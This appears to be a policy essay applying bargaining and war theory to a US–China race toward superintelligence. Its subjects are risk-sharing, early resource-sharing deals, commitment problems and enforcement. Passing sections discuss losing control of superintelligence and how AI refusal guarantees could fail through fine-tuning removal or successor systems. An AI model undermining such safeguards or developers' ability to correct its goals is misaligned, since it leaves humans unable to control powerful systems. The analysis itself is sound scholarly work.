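The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar contest between nuclear powers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because the war would destroy the country that made the threat. But a government can credibly do something that creates some risk of war, and leave its opponent to decide whether to give way before war breaks out. Schelling called this brinkmanship. When the United States blockaded Cuba in 1962, for instance, a frightened captain on either side could have started a war that neither government wanted. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

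It is possible to work out how much risk each side would run. Suppose the leader demands 90% of the prize and the trailing party demands 22%, so they are 12 points apart, and a catastrophe would cost each side a further 1. The leader can settle for 78% now or hold out for 90%. It will hold out if the chance q of catastrophe satisfies:

0.9(1 − q) − q > 0.78

That holds while q is below 6.3%. The same calculation for the trailing party, which could settle for 10% or hold out for 22%, gives a limit of 9.8%. The trailing party is willing to accept more risk than the leader because it has less to lose, even though it fears the catastrophe just as much. Rasmusen's reasoning about breakdowns applies here, since a breakdown ruins both sides. If the trailing party's further loss were 2 instead of 1, its limit would drop to 5.4%, and the leader would accept more risk.

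An AI race is harder to manage than the Cuban missile crisis, in which either side could end most of the danger by backing down. A government that stops its own AI programme doesn't stop its rival's, and the rival may be the less careful of the two.

### Close races and the danger of knowing too much

The calculations so far treat r as fixed, but racers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, everyone suffers a disaster.

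A team gets a score of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose safety s. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of its rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the added risk of disaster means it loses ε/2 on average. The gain and the loss balance when s is μ/(2e). If μ is at least 2e, neither team reduces safety at all.

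If both capabilities are public and the better team leads by Δ, then at e = 1 that team sets its safety at Δ, the highest level that keeps it ahead of a rival that drops every precaution. A team with a tiny lead therefore takes almost no precautions. The next table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
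| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

So the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Which of the other two cases is riskier can vary. If capability matters little and enmity is low (μ and e both 0.5), the risk is 78% when two teams each know only their own capability and 67% when they also know each other's.

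Two governments bargaining over their odds of winning need to know roughly where they stand, and inspectors would tell them. But if the talks then failed, the governments would race with better information than before, and they would race more dangerously if inspections had shown that they were close.

The model also suggests that shared risk helps a trailing party least when it is far behind. At e = 1 with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.7 ahead is sure to win and accepts a 30% risk of disaster. The Nash split is then 85–15. A leader that is 1 ahead can win with full precautions, so the risk is zero and it doesn't need a deal.

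### Whether self-interest would stop a race

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reasons for racing are reasons not to race. A superintelligence that could defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the paper adds that the sudden progress needed for a decisive lead would make losing control more likely. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and armed forces.

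The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race whatever the other did. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one half. AI Frontiers similarly argues that inspections can be less reliable when a race would be worse.

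This depends on what states want. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that they mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate the world, and thought it had a 99% chance of controlling its AI, might prefer to race alone. The paper also gives an example in which even a state concerned only with survival would build superintelligence. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

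*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* turns such cases into a model with two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. A state that races alone gains speed. With the settings used below, racing alone raises a laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The outcome depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely. There are four possibilities, which the paper calls worlds:

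- Preemption: both states race.
- Trust: each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

If the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas give these ranges for C:

| Odds of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
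| 90–10 | below 0.97 | never | 0.97 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

A government that thinks extinction is many times worse than defeat would be in the last column. A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause more likely. If a safe defeat were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, two states with 90–10 odds would both pause once C passed about 2.3.

Subversion can shift the bargain toward the weaker state. Suppose the odds are 90–10, the risk is 15%, and C is 1 for both states. If both raced after failed talks, the split would be 84–16, as in the earlier table. But at this level of C, the frontrunner would rather pause even if its rival raced. The disagreement payoffs are then about 0.62 and 0.23, and dividing the surplus evenly gives a split of roughly 69–31. The frontrunner's share is 15 points lower because its rival can count on it to pause if talks fail.

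The 15% figure is an assumption informed by surveys. The paper cites typical estimates of about 5% for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to similarly bad outcomes. The surveys did not cover how much a pause would lower the risk, and the model assumes that a pause removes it.

The paper also argues that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government AI safety institutes. These show concern, but they don't show that any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

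### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A laboratory experiment suggests another reason why shared fear may not be enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

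Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avert catastrophe. A student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6, and a student who expected the others to buy their share had good reason to pay. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. For them, each chip beyond the first 100 lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That was worth about €0.20 to the buyer, including the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the whole group. Since the chip cost €1, buying it benefited the group but left the buyer worse off.

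The experimenters also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss:

| What the students knew | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. When students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while most of those who did not know it bought fewer than they had pledged.

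Better information helped only when it was very precise. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Four groups in ten succeeded when the threshold lay between 145 and 155, but none did when it lay between 140 and 160. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game in which some groups received a warning halfway through. Judged against the same $120 threshold, 90% of groups that knew it from the start would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that only ever knew a wide range. Of the groups that received a precise warning, 70% would have succeeded, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement was not statistically significant.

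Governments developing AI are in a similar position to the unsuccessful groups, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it. Each government can tell itself that one more advance is probably safe. Cooperation may be harder than in the experiment, because a state that cheats on a pause might win the race, while a student who bought too few chips saved only a few euros. But two governments can watch each other more closely than ten students who decide at the same moment.

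### When the parties disagree about the risk

Two governments can look at the same evidence and reach different values of r. Rendall and colleagues think it very hard to predict how advanced AI will affect international relations, so neither side could easily prove the other wrong. Each would work out its own disagreement payoff from its own estimate. With p at 0.9 and further losses of 1 on each side, the Nash solution gives:

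| Leader's estimate of r | Trailing party's estimate of r | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 30% | 5% | 64% |
| 5% | 30% | 100% |

In the last row, the trailing party fears the race so much that it would give up its whole share to avoid it, and the leader sees little reason to offer it any. A leader that saw no risk would refuse anything below 90%. The trailing party therefore gains from evidence that alarms the leader, unless that evidence alarms the trailing party even more.

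### What a deal might leave unsettled

The basic formula also assumes that a deal brings the risk down to zero. In practice, other countries or companies might carry on, or the parties might resume work before anyone knew how to control the result. If a risk q remains after the deal and both sides would lose equally, the leader's share of whatever survives is:

((1 − r)p + (r − q)/2)/(1 − q)

With p at 0.9 and r at 0.3, the leader gets 78% if the deal removes the risk, 81% if a 10% risk remains and 85% if a 20% risk remains. If the deal doesn't reduce the risk at all, the leader keeps its original 90%.

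Even a perfectly safe pause might not give the trailing party a larger share. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states that both pause do not divide anything. One of them still wins later, with the same odds as before but without the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning (p = 0.9), racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe (r = 0.3), and each party loses a further 1 if catastrophe occurs. The pause then raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.9 and the trailing party's from −0.23 to 0.1, so the leader gets 0.57 of the combined gain of 0.9. The Nash solution would split that gain equally, at 0.45 each, and leave the trailing party with 22% instead of 10%.

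A leader would prefer to negotiate about safety alone, and a trailing party would want the same agreement to settle each party's share of the long-term future. Once the leader has secured a pause, it no longer needs to offer a share in return for one. But a trailing party that holds out for a share prolongs a race that it may fear more than the leader does. The new dialogue between the United States and China is about safety, so it could succeed completely without changing what either country expects to own.

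## Why a deal is worth more before the winner is known

If the United States and China agree only on safety for now, they postpone dividing long-term resources. Forethought's essay on early agreements argues that this delay has a downside, and compares such agreements to house insurance. An owner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. Once it has struck, they have nothing left to trade. Likewise, two powers can insure each other against losing the AI race only while either could still lose.

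### How the surplus shrinks

Forethought's example is the two-power model used earlier, in which the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and each tenfold increase is worth the same. The surplus is what remains once each power has received its certainty equivalent, the least it would accept instead of racing. If p is the leader's chance of winning, the surplus comes to:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

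| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader accepts | Surplus as a share of all resources | Would both accept an equal split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 98.0% | Yes |
| 90% | 39.8% | 60.2% | Yes |
| 95% | 63.1% | 36.9% | No |
| 99% | 91.2% | 8.8% | No |

The limit of about 92% noted earlier applies to each power's odds, so both accept an equal split only while p is between about 8% and 92%.

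### Why waiting loses surplus on average

Forethought proves that waiting shrinks the surplus from a deal on average, whatever the odds are today. A trailing party that waits might see its odds improve, and the surplus would then grow.

The proof combines two facts. If both sides reason well from the same information, today's estimate of p is also their best forecast of tomorrow's. If they expected it to rise, they would already have raised it. The other fact is that S is concave, which means that its graph bends downwards everywhere, like an arch. Its second derivative is always negative:

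S″(p) = −16(ln 10)²(10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p)))

The surplus from a deal forms an arch when plotted against the leader's chance of winning, so the average surplus at two different chances is always lower than the surplus midway between them. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance today, and news over the next year will move it to 90% or 70% with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. Next year it will be 6,016 (at 90%) or 9,353 (at 70%), which averages 7,685, so waiting reduces the expected surplus by 724 units.

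### Who gains from delay

If the two powers sign a year later, they still have all 10,000 units to divide, including those 724. The surplus shrinks because the smallest shares the two sides would accept by then add up to more.

Suppose the powers split the surplus evenly in units. Signing today gives the leader 5,789 units and the trailing party 4,211. If they wait, the leader will get 6,989 after good news and 5,308 after bad news. It values that gamble as much as 6,091 guaranteed units, so it prefers to wait. The trailing party values waiting at 3,759 units, so it wants to sign now.

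Forethought's solution is a side payment. The trailing party could offer the leader 6,150 units today and keep 3,850, which would leave both better off than waiting. The payment is possible because waiting is worth only about 9,850 units to the two sides combined, about 150 less than signing now.

That saving is only 1.5% of the resources, much less than one might expect from the 724-unit fall in the surplus. If the powers are sure to sign next year, a year's delay loses nothing more than this. The serious danger is that they never sign, because each year of waiting brings some chance that one side wins and no longer needs a deal. The whole surplus is then lost.

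The leader's preference for waiting also depends on how the two sides bargain. Under Nash's solution, the leader gets 78.5% today and values waiting at 78.0%, while the trailing party gets 21.5% and values waiting at about 19%. Both would therefore rather sign now, and no side payment is needed. Shares under Nash's solution follow the odds closely, so waiting is a roughly fair gamble for each side, which a risk-averse party dislikes. Under the even split in units, the leader prefers to wait because it would gain 1,200 units from good news and lose only about 480 from bad news.

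### When the two sides see different odds

Forethought assumes that both powers agree on p, but in its example a deal is still possible even if they disagree considerably. If each power thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would insist on 3,981 units, which still leaves about 2,000 to share. If the two are equally confident, a deal becomes impossible only when each is more than about 92% sure of winning. Much less overconfidence would rule out a deal if both valued resources in proportion to the amount. If each then thought it had a 60% chance of winning, they would together demand 120% of the prize, unless the costs or dangers of racing made up the difference.

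Disagreement is a bigger problem for the case for signing early. A government that thinks its rival underestimates it will expect to get better terms next year, after the news has proved it right. If both governments think this, both will wait.

James Fearon, the political scientist Tomasik cited on settlements, explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rivals may fail to correct such errors by talking. Each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. In one of his examples, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were confident of victory, while the Japanese thought their chances were about even. Japan could not easily have persuaded Russia of its strength without revealing military plans on which that strength depended.

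An AI laboratory with a secret breakthrough has the same difficulty. Suppose the prize is worth 100, both sides are risk-neutral, and racing would use up a tenth of what each side expects to win. The leader can make one final offer. It believes there is an 80% chance that its rival has 10% odds of winning, and a 20% chance that a breakthrough has raised those odds to 40%. The rival knows which is true. It would accept 9 without a breakthrough but insist on 36 with one.

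If the leader offers 36, it is sure of a deal and keeps 64. If it offers 9, it has a four-in-five chance of keeping 91, and otherwise ends up in a race worth 54 to it. The low offer is worth 83.6 on average, so the leader makes it and accepts a one-in-five chance of a race that both sides would have preferred to avoid. It would offer 36 only if it thought the rival was at least 73% likely to have a breakthrough. Announcing a breakthrough would not help the rival, because a rival without one would say the same thing, and proving it might mean showing the leader how to copy it.

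Fearon's problem is much milder in Forethought's example. With the same two possible sets of odds, the trailing party would accept 2.5 units under one set and 40 under the other. A leader that fears losing would willingly give up the extra 37 units out of 10,000 to be sure of a deal. Private information is most likely to block agreement when the surplus is small, which in this model happens when one side is already close to certain of winning.

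### How much depends on the other assumptions

The argument relies on resources becoming less valuable to a party as it gets more of them. If both powers are risk-neutral and racing causes no losses, the surplus from a deal is zero whatever the odds, and the powers lose nothing by waiting. If only the leader is risk-neutral, the surplus is 49% at even odds and 10% at 90–10 odds.

A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity for its citizens probably resembles the risk-averse case, since a tiny part of the long-term resources might be enough to provide both. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral goals may value resources more nearly in proportion to the amount, and a government led by such people would have less reason to share. The figures also assume that the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser kept 2,000 of the 10,000 units, the surplus at even odds would be 20%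 instead of 98%.

Treating each country as a single party also ignores the possibility that a government can't make the winning company honor a treaty. In the earlier example with three American laboratories, the United States had a 90% chance of producing the winner, but its government could take over a winning company only half the time. A treaty between governments would therefore leave a 45% chance that an American company won and did not consider itself bound, so China would concede much less in return for the American promise.

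Adding parties to a deal increases the gains from it but makes it harder to reach. Three powers with equal odds would each settle for about 22 units, leaving a surplus of over 99%. But Forethought, discussing deals among many individuals, points out that any one of them can hold out for better terms. It also writes that voluntary deals like these hurt nobody else, which is true in a model with only two powers. With three, a country with a small chance of winning could lose that chance if the other two joined forces.

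The parties also don't need to know exactly how much they are dividing, because they can agree on percentages. Uncertainty about the total can even make further deals possible. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each get either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if they each get 100, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 if they each get 10. The deal raises Annie's average from 55 units to 66. Bob now values his gamble as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

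People can make similar trades over moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case resources would matter to her a hundred times as much. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all of his if the theory turns out to be true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it turns out to be false. Her expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his from 50 to 50.4. Between two equally rich powers, such a trade can at most roughly double what one side has in the case it cares about more, because that side can buy only what the other owns.

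### Deciding before anyone understands the prize

Forethought takes seriously the drawback that parties to an early deal would give up vast resources before they had thought carefully about what they wanted. The worry is that some people will later realise their reasoning was bad from the start, by which time they can no longer earn back what they signed away. This differs from losing a fair bet, which the loser can still think was sensible.

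Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had no experience of share markets and were living through hyperinflation. They sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

One safeguard is a cap. Forethought suggests that individuals might commit no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap of this kind would work surprisingly well for the two powers. Suppose they agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units:

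| Power's chance of winning | Value of racing with no deal | Value with a promise of one-tenth to the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 units | 1,246 units |
| 50% | 100 units | 3,000 units |
| 90% | 3,981 units | 7,225 units |

Each power gains a great deal at any of these odds, because its worst outcome is no longer worth close to nothing. At even odds, an equal split would be worth 5,000 units to each, so the small promise secures most of the benefit. It also leaves nine-tenths of the resources uncommitted until people know more.

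An expiry date is another safeguard. An initial agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, and the powers would commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. But if one power is ahead by then, the new terms will reflect its lead, and much of the insurance will be gone. Both powers might also race to strengthen their positions before the expiry date, which could destroy the original agreement. A permanent promise of a small share avoids these problems, so a cap seems better suited to rival powers than an expiry date.

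Forethought also proposes tests of whether the parties understand what they are signing, and rules for voiding a deal that was clearly unwise given what they could have known. The parties could name a future AI model to make that judgment. A voiding rule need not destroy the deal's value as insurance. At even odds, an equal split with a 20% chance of falling through is worth about 2,290 units to each side, compared with 100 for racing. This assumes that the decision to void the deal doesn't depend on who won. The winner would always have a motive to call the deal a mistake, so the two sides would need a judge that neither could influence.

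Forethought thinks resource-sharing deals between major powers are the most promising kind of early agreement and the hardest to achieve. Its case for making some deal early is convincing if governments are risk-averse and the loser of the race could end up with nearly nothing. The case for settling everything early is much weaker, because a modest guarantee provides most of the protection.

### What the United States and China are negotiating

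As far as is publicly known, the two governments are not negotiating anything of this kind. They held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". The word "benefits" leaves some room to discuss sharing, but the topics reported since are about safety. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the November agenda, predicts that the two sides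 would discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries.

UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or produced anything. The presidents reached an understanding on military AI at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, but neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

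The wider political signals do not point towards a division of the future either. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at the same summit, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quoted Elbridge Colby, the US undersecretary of defense for policy, as insisting on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. He also said that the United States was open to making "a deal of some kind", but he was talking about regional security. No government is known to have proposed sharing the long-term resources that AI might bring within reach.

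Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a grand bargain on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he adds that Trump is more comfortable approving talks about AI because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence may help the safety dialogue, but in Forethought's model a leader sure of winning has the least to gain from sharing.

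The dialogue could still make a later deal easier. If the two countries compare methods of testing advanced models, as Bessent expects, they may come closer to agreeing on who is ahead. But each would have a reason to keep its best model out of the comparison.

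## Why the winner might not keep the deal

Suppose the United States and China sign the modest deal described above, in which the winner of the race gives the loser a tenth of the long-term resources. Once one side has won, the loser can no longer hurt it, and no court or army can make the winner hand over that share. A trailing party that foresees this will put little value on the promise and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

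This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it. Fearon treats it as separate from the problem of private information described earlier. Two states can end up at war even if they know each other's strength exactly and their aims never change.

### Why present concessions cannot replace a lost future

A rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it has a strong reason to offer its rival generous terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most such a state can credibly offer. It can hand over everything the two could divide today, but it can promise only the part of the future that it would still be willing to give up once it is strong.

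For the AI case, let everything the parties could divide before the transition be worth 1, and the long-term future V. The trailing party would win a fight with chance w₀ now, and with a smaller chance w₁ after the leader has pulled ahead. Fighting now costs it c, and the winner of a fight takes everything. If the trailing party keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is the whole of the present and then w₁V, since the leader will later have no reason to concede more than that. It therefore fights now if:

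w₀(1 + V) − c > 1 + w₁V

If V is 1,000, w₀ is 0.4 and w₁ is 0.05, fighting is worth 400.4 minus the cost of war, and peace is worth at most 51. Peace therefore holds only if war costs more than about 349. The next table uses the same chances of winning with different values of V.

| Value of the future (V) | War cost needed to keep the peace | As a share of everything at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% |
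| 10 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 100 | 34.4 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 349.4 | 35% |

The leader can secure peace by handing over the present when the future is worth no more than the present. But if the future's value, V, is 1,000, the same concession lowers the necessary war cost by only 1, from 350.4 to 349.4, because nothing the leader can give away today makes up for losing a future that holds nearly all the value.

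The inequality assumes that a later fight would cost the leader nothing. If it would be costly, the leader would concede more to avoid it. In Powell's restatement of a model by Fearon, a fight at any time destroys a fraction d of everything, and the declining state's chance of winning falls by Δ. If both states are very patient, the declining one attacks when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

With the example's fall of 0.35, peace holds if war would destroy more than about 26% of the prize. This threshold is lower than 35% because the leader now also has a reason to avoid a later war. A nuclear arsenal that would survive the transition therefore makes the leader's promises easier to believe.

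Powell shows that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus from avoiding a fight. He stresses large, rapid shifts because a state that rises slowly can keep making concessions to its rival along the way. Such concessions help less with AI, because most of what there is to divide arrives after the shift.

A concession can also change the balance of power by itself, for example when states bargain over high ground such as the Golan Heights. In another of Fearon's models, the states never fight if each concession adds only a little to the other side's strength. The stronger state keeps making demands that its rival is just willing to accept. Powell shows that war can follow if one concession shifts power sharply, for instance when the next strip of land contains a mountain pass. Permission to build one more data centre might shift power a little or a lot, and neither government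 could be sure which.

### Whether a trailing party would start a war

A state wages preventive war when it attacks because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Opinions differ widely on whether AI could cause one. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who think preventive conflict most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence.

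Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers without experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate a rival's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

Each of these doubts changes a number in the inequality. If the trailing party sees only a 10% chance that the leader will pull ahead, and otherwise expects its own chance of winning to stay at 40%, its later chance averages 36.5%. The war cost needed to keep the peace then falls from 349 to 34. If instead the trailing party had only a 10% chance of winning today and still expected a 5% chance later, the war cost needed would be 49.

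V also depends on the government. One that cares mainly about its living citizens might set V at 10 or less, and its losses in a nuclear war could easily exceed the 2.9 needed to deter it. A government that cared a great deal about distant galaxies would have more reason to fight over them.

But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out preventive war. States might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In the example, if the perceived chance that the leader will pull ahead rises from 10% to 50%, the necessary war cost rises from 34 to 174. But by then, the trailing party's chance of winning a fight might have fallen. A deliberate attack seems unlikely while governments regard superintelligence as speculation, but their view could change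 quickly and leave little time to negotiate.

### How large a promise the winner might keep

In Patell and Guest's model, the winner's promise to its rival is credible only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain. If the winner values resources in proportion to their amount, a promise to give the rival a tenth of the future needs a penalty worth at least a tenth of the future to the winner.

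A small promise would give most of the benefit of an early deal, and a risk-averse winner would be easier to hold to it than to a large one. In Forethought's two-power example, utility runs from 0 for a party that gets nothing to 4 for one that gets everything. A winner that had promised the loser a tenth would gain about 0.05 by breaking the promise, while the loser would gain 3 if the winner kept it. If the winner had promised half, it would gain about 0.30 by breaking the promise.

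Patell and Guest study an even smaller promise. They want the United States to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" them, which means threatening their survival as states. A rival could receive that assurance and still get no share of the long-term resources.

### Balanced growth with retaliation

Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step, keeping roughly the balance they first agreed on. If one grew too fast or grabbed extra resources, the other would retaliate. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing, both cared enough about future cooperation, and, most importantly, no single violation could be decisive.

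Even a patient power has reason to break the deal if doing so brings a larger permanent gain. Suppose cooperation brings each power 1 unit of benefit a year forever. If a violation gains 10 units once and ends all cooperation, a power that is patient enough does better by cooperating. But if a violation gains 2 units a year forever, it is worth twice as much as cooperating, however patient the power is.

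Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may not be able to keep the peace. Meeting every day does not help, because whoever gets shot cannot retaliate.

Arms control offers some precedent for preventing a decisive violation. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to check compliance with limits on their nuclear arsenals, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable. With AI, Forethought worries that a power might secretly acquire the technology it needed to break away from the agreement.

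### AI systems that bind their owners

A government could instead hand some decisions to AI systems that would carry out the deal even against its wishes. Forethought describes systems that retaliate automatically, like the Soviet "Dead Hand" nuclear system, but with responses proportional to the violation. A country could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement.

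Patell and Guest call a version of this "automatic degradation". For example, a device might cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked a little like this. If one party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty on a country's defences is much more dangerous, because an enemy could fake the evidence that triggers it.

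Another proposal is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an attack. Its owner might fake an attack so that it can fire, and a rival might stop it from detecting a real one. Simpler restrictions are harder to fool. A missile that disables itself over Chinese airspace only has to detect its location, not work out who started the war. But restricting a few missiles would reassure nobody if the rest of the arsenal had no such limits.

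The most ambitious measures are foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for the United States to trample a rival. Its AI systems might, for instance, refuse to design the necessary weapons. Patell and Guest see several ways for this to fail:

- Developers do not yet know how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training.
- A rival would have to inspect the systems it knew about and also satisfy itself that there were no secret ones.
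- AI that only helped with ordinary science could still produce discoveries with military uses.
- A system that kept its promise might help build a successor that did not.

The risk of losing the guarantee grows with each generation of successors. If each new system had a 97% chance of inheriting it intact, the guarantee would survive 20 generations only about 54% of the time. A guarantee that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because developers need to be able to change an AI system's goals if they discover a mistake.

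### A joint enforcer or a joint AI project

The two powers could also create the enforcer that the deal lacks. Forethought imagines the United States and China jointly building an impartial military, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to punish either of them. In the past, the obvious objection to a world police force was that everyone would try to capture it. Forethought thinks this could matter less if both sides designed the controlling AI together, since its motivations might be tamper-proof and easy to check.

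That hope depends on solving the same control and inspection problems that make foreclosure guarantees difficult. The enforcer would also have to keep up with both countries as they grew. If one country's AI improved faster than the enforcer's, that country could eventually ignore the enforcer.

Forethought also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for the major powers to develop frontier AI together. A joint project would remove the question of who wins, unless one partner secretly had a better project. But the country that hosted the computers might seize them, so the partners would probably have to split them between their territories. Members of the European Union merged trade policy and other functions over decades, partly to make war between them less likely, but a race to transformative AI might allow only a few years.

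Forethought is unsure whether any of these arrangements would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine them. It also says leaders may find the most promising ones too strange or untested to accept.

### Costly signals and escrow

Patell and Guest also ask what the United States could do alone to make its promises more believable. They distinguish four ways for a state to attach a cost to its word:

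| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: the state pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass the government if it lied | A dominant state may not care |
| Sunk cost: the state pays now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow its rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost: the state pays later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same work | An aggressive state would pay too |
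| Reducible cost: the state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs often work when a state wants to show that it will fight, because a bluffer may not want to bear them. They don't work for showing restraint, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one does. It can accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would, wait until it is dominant, and then attack.

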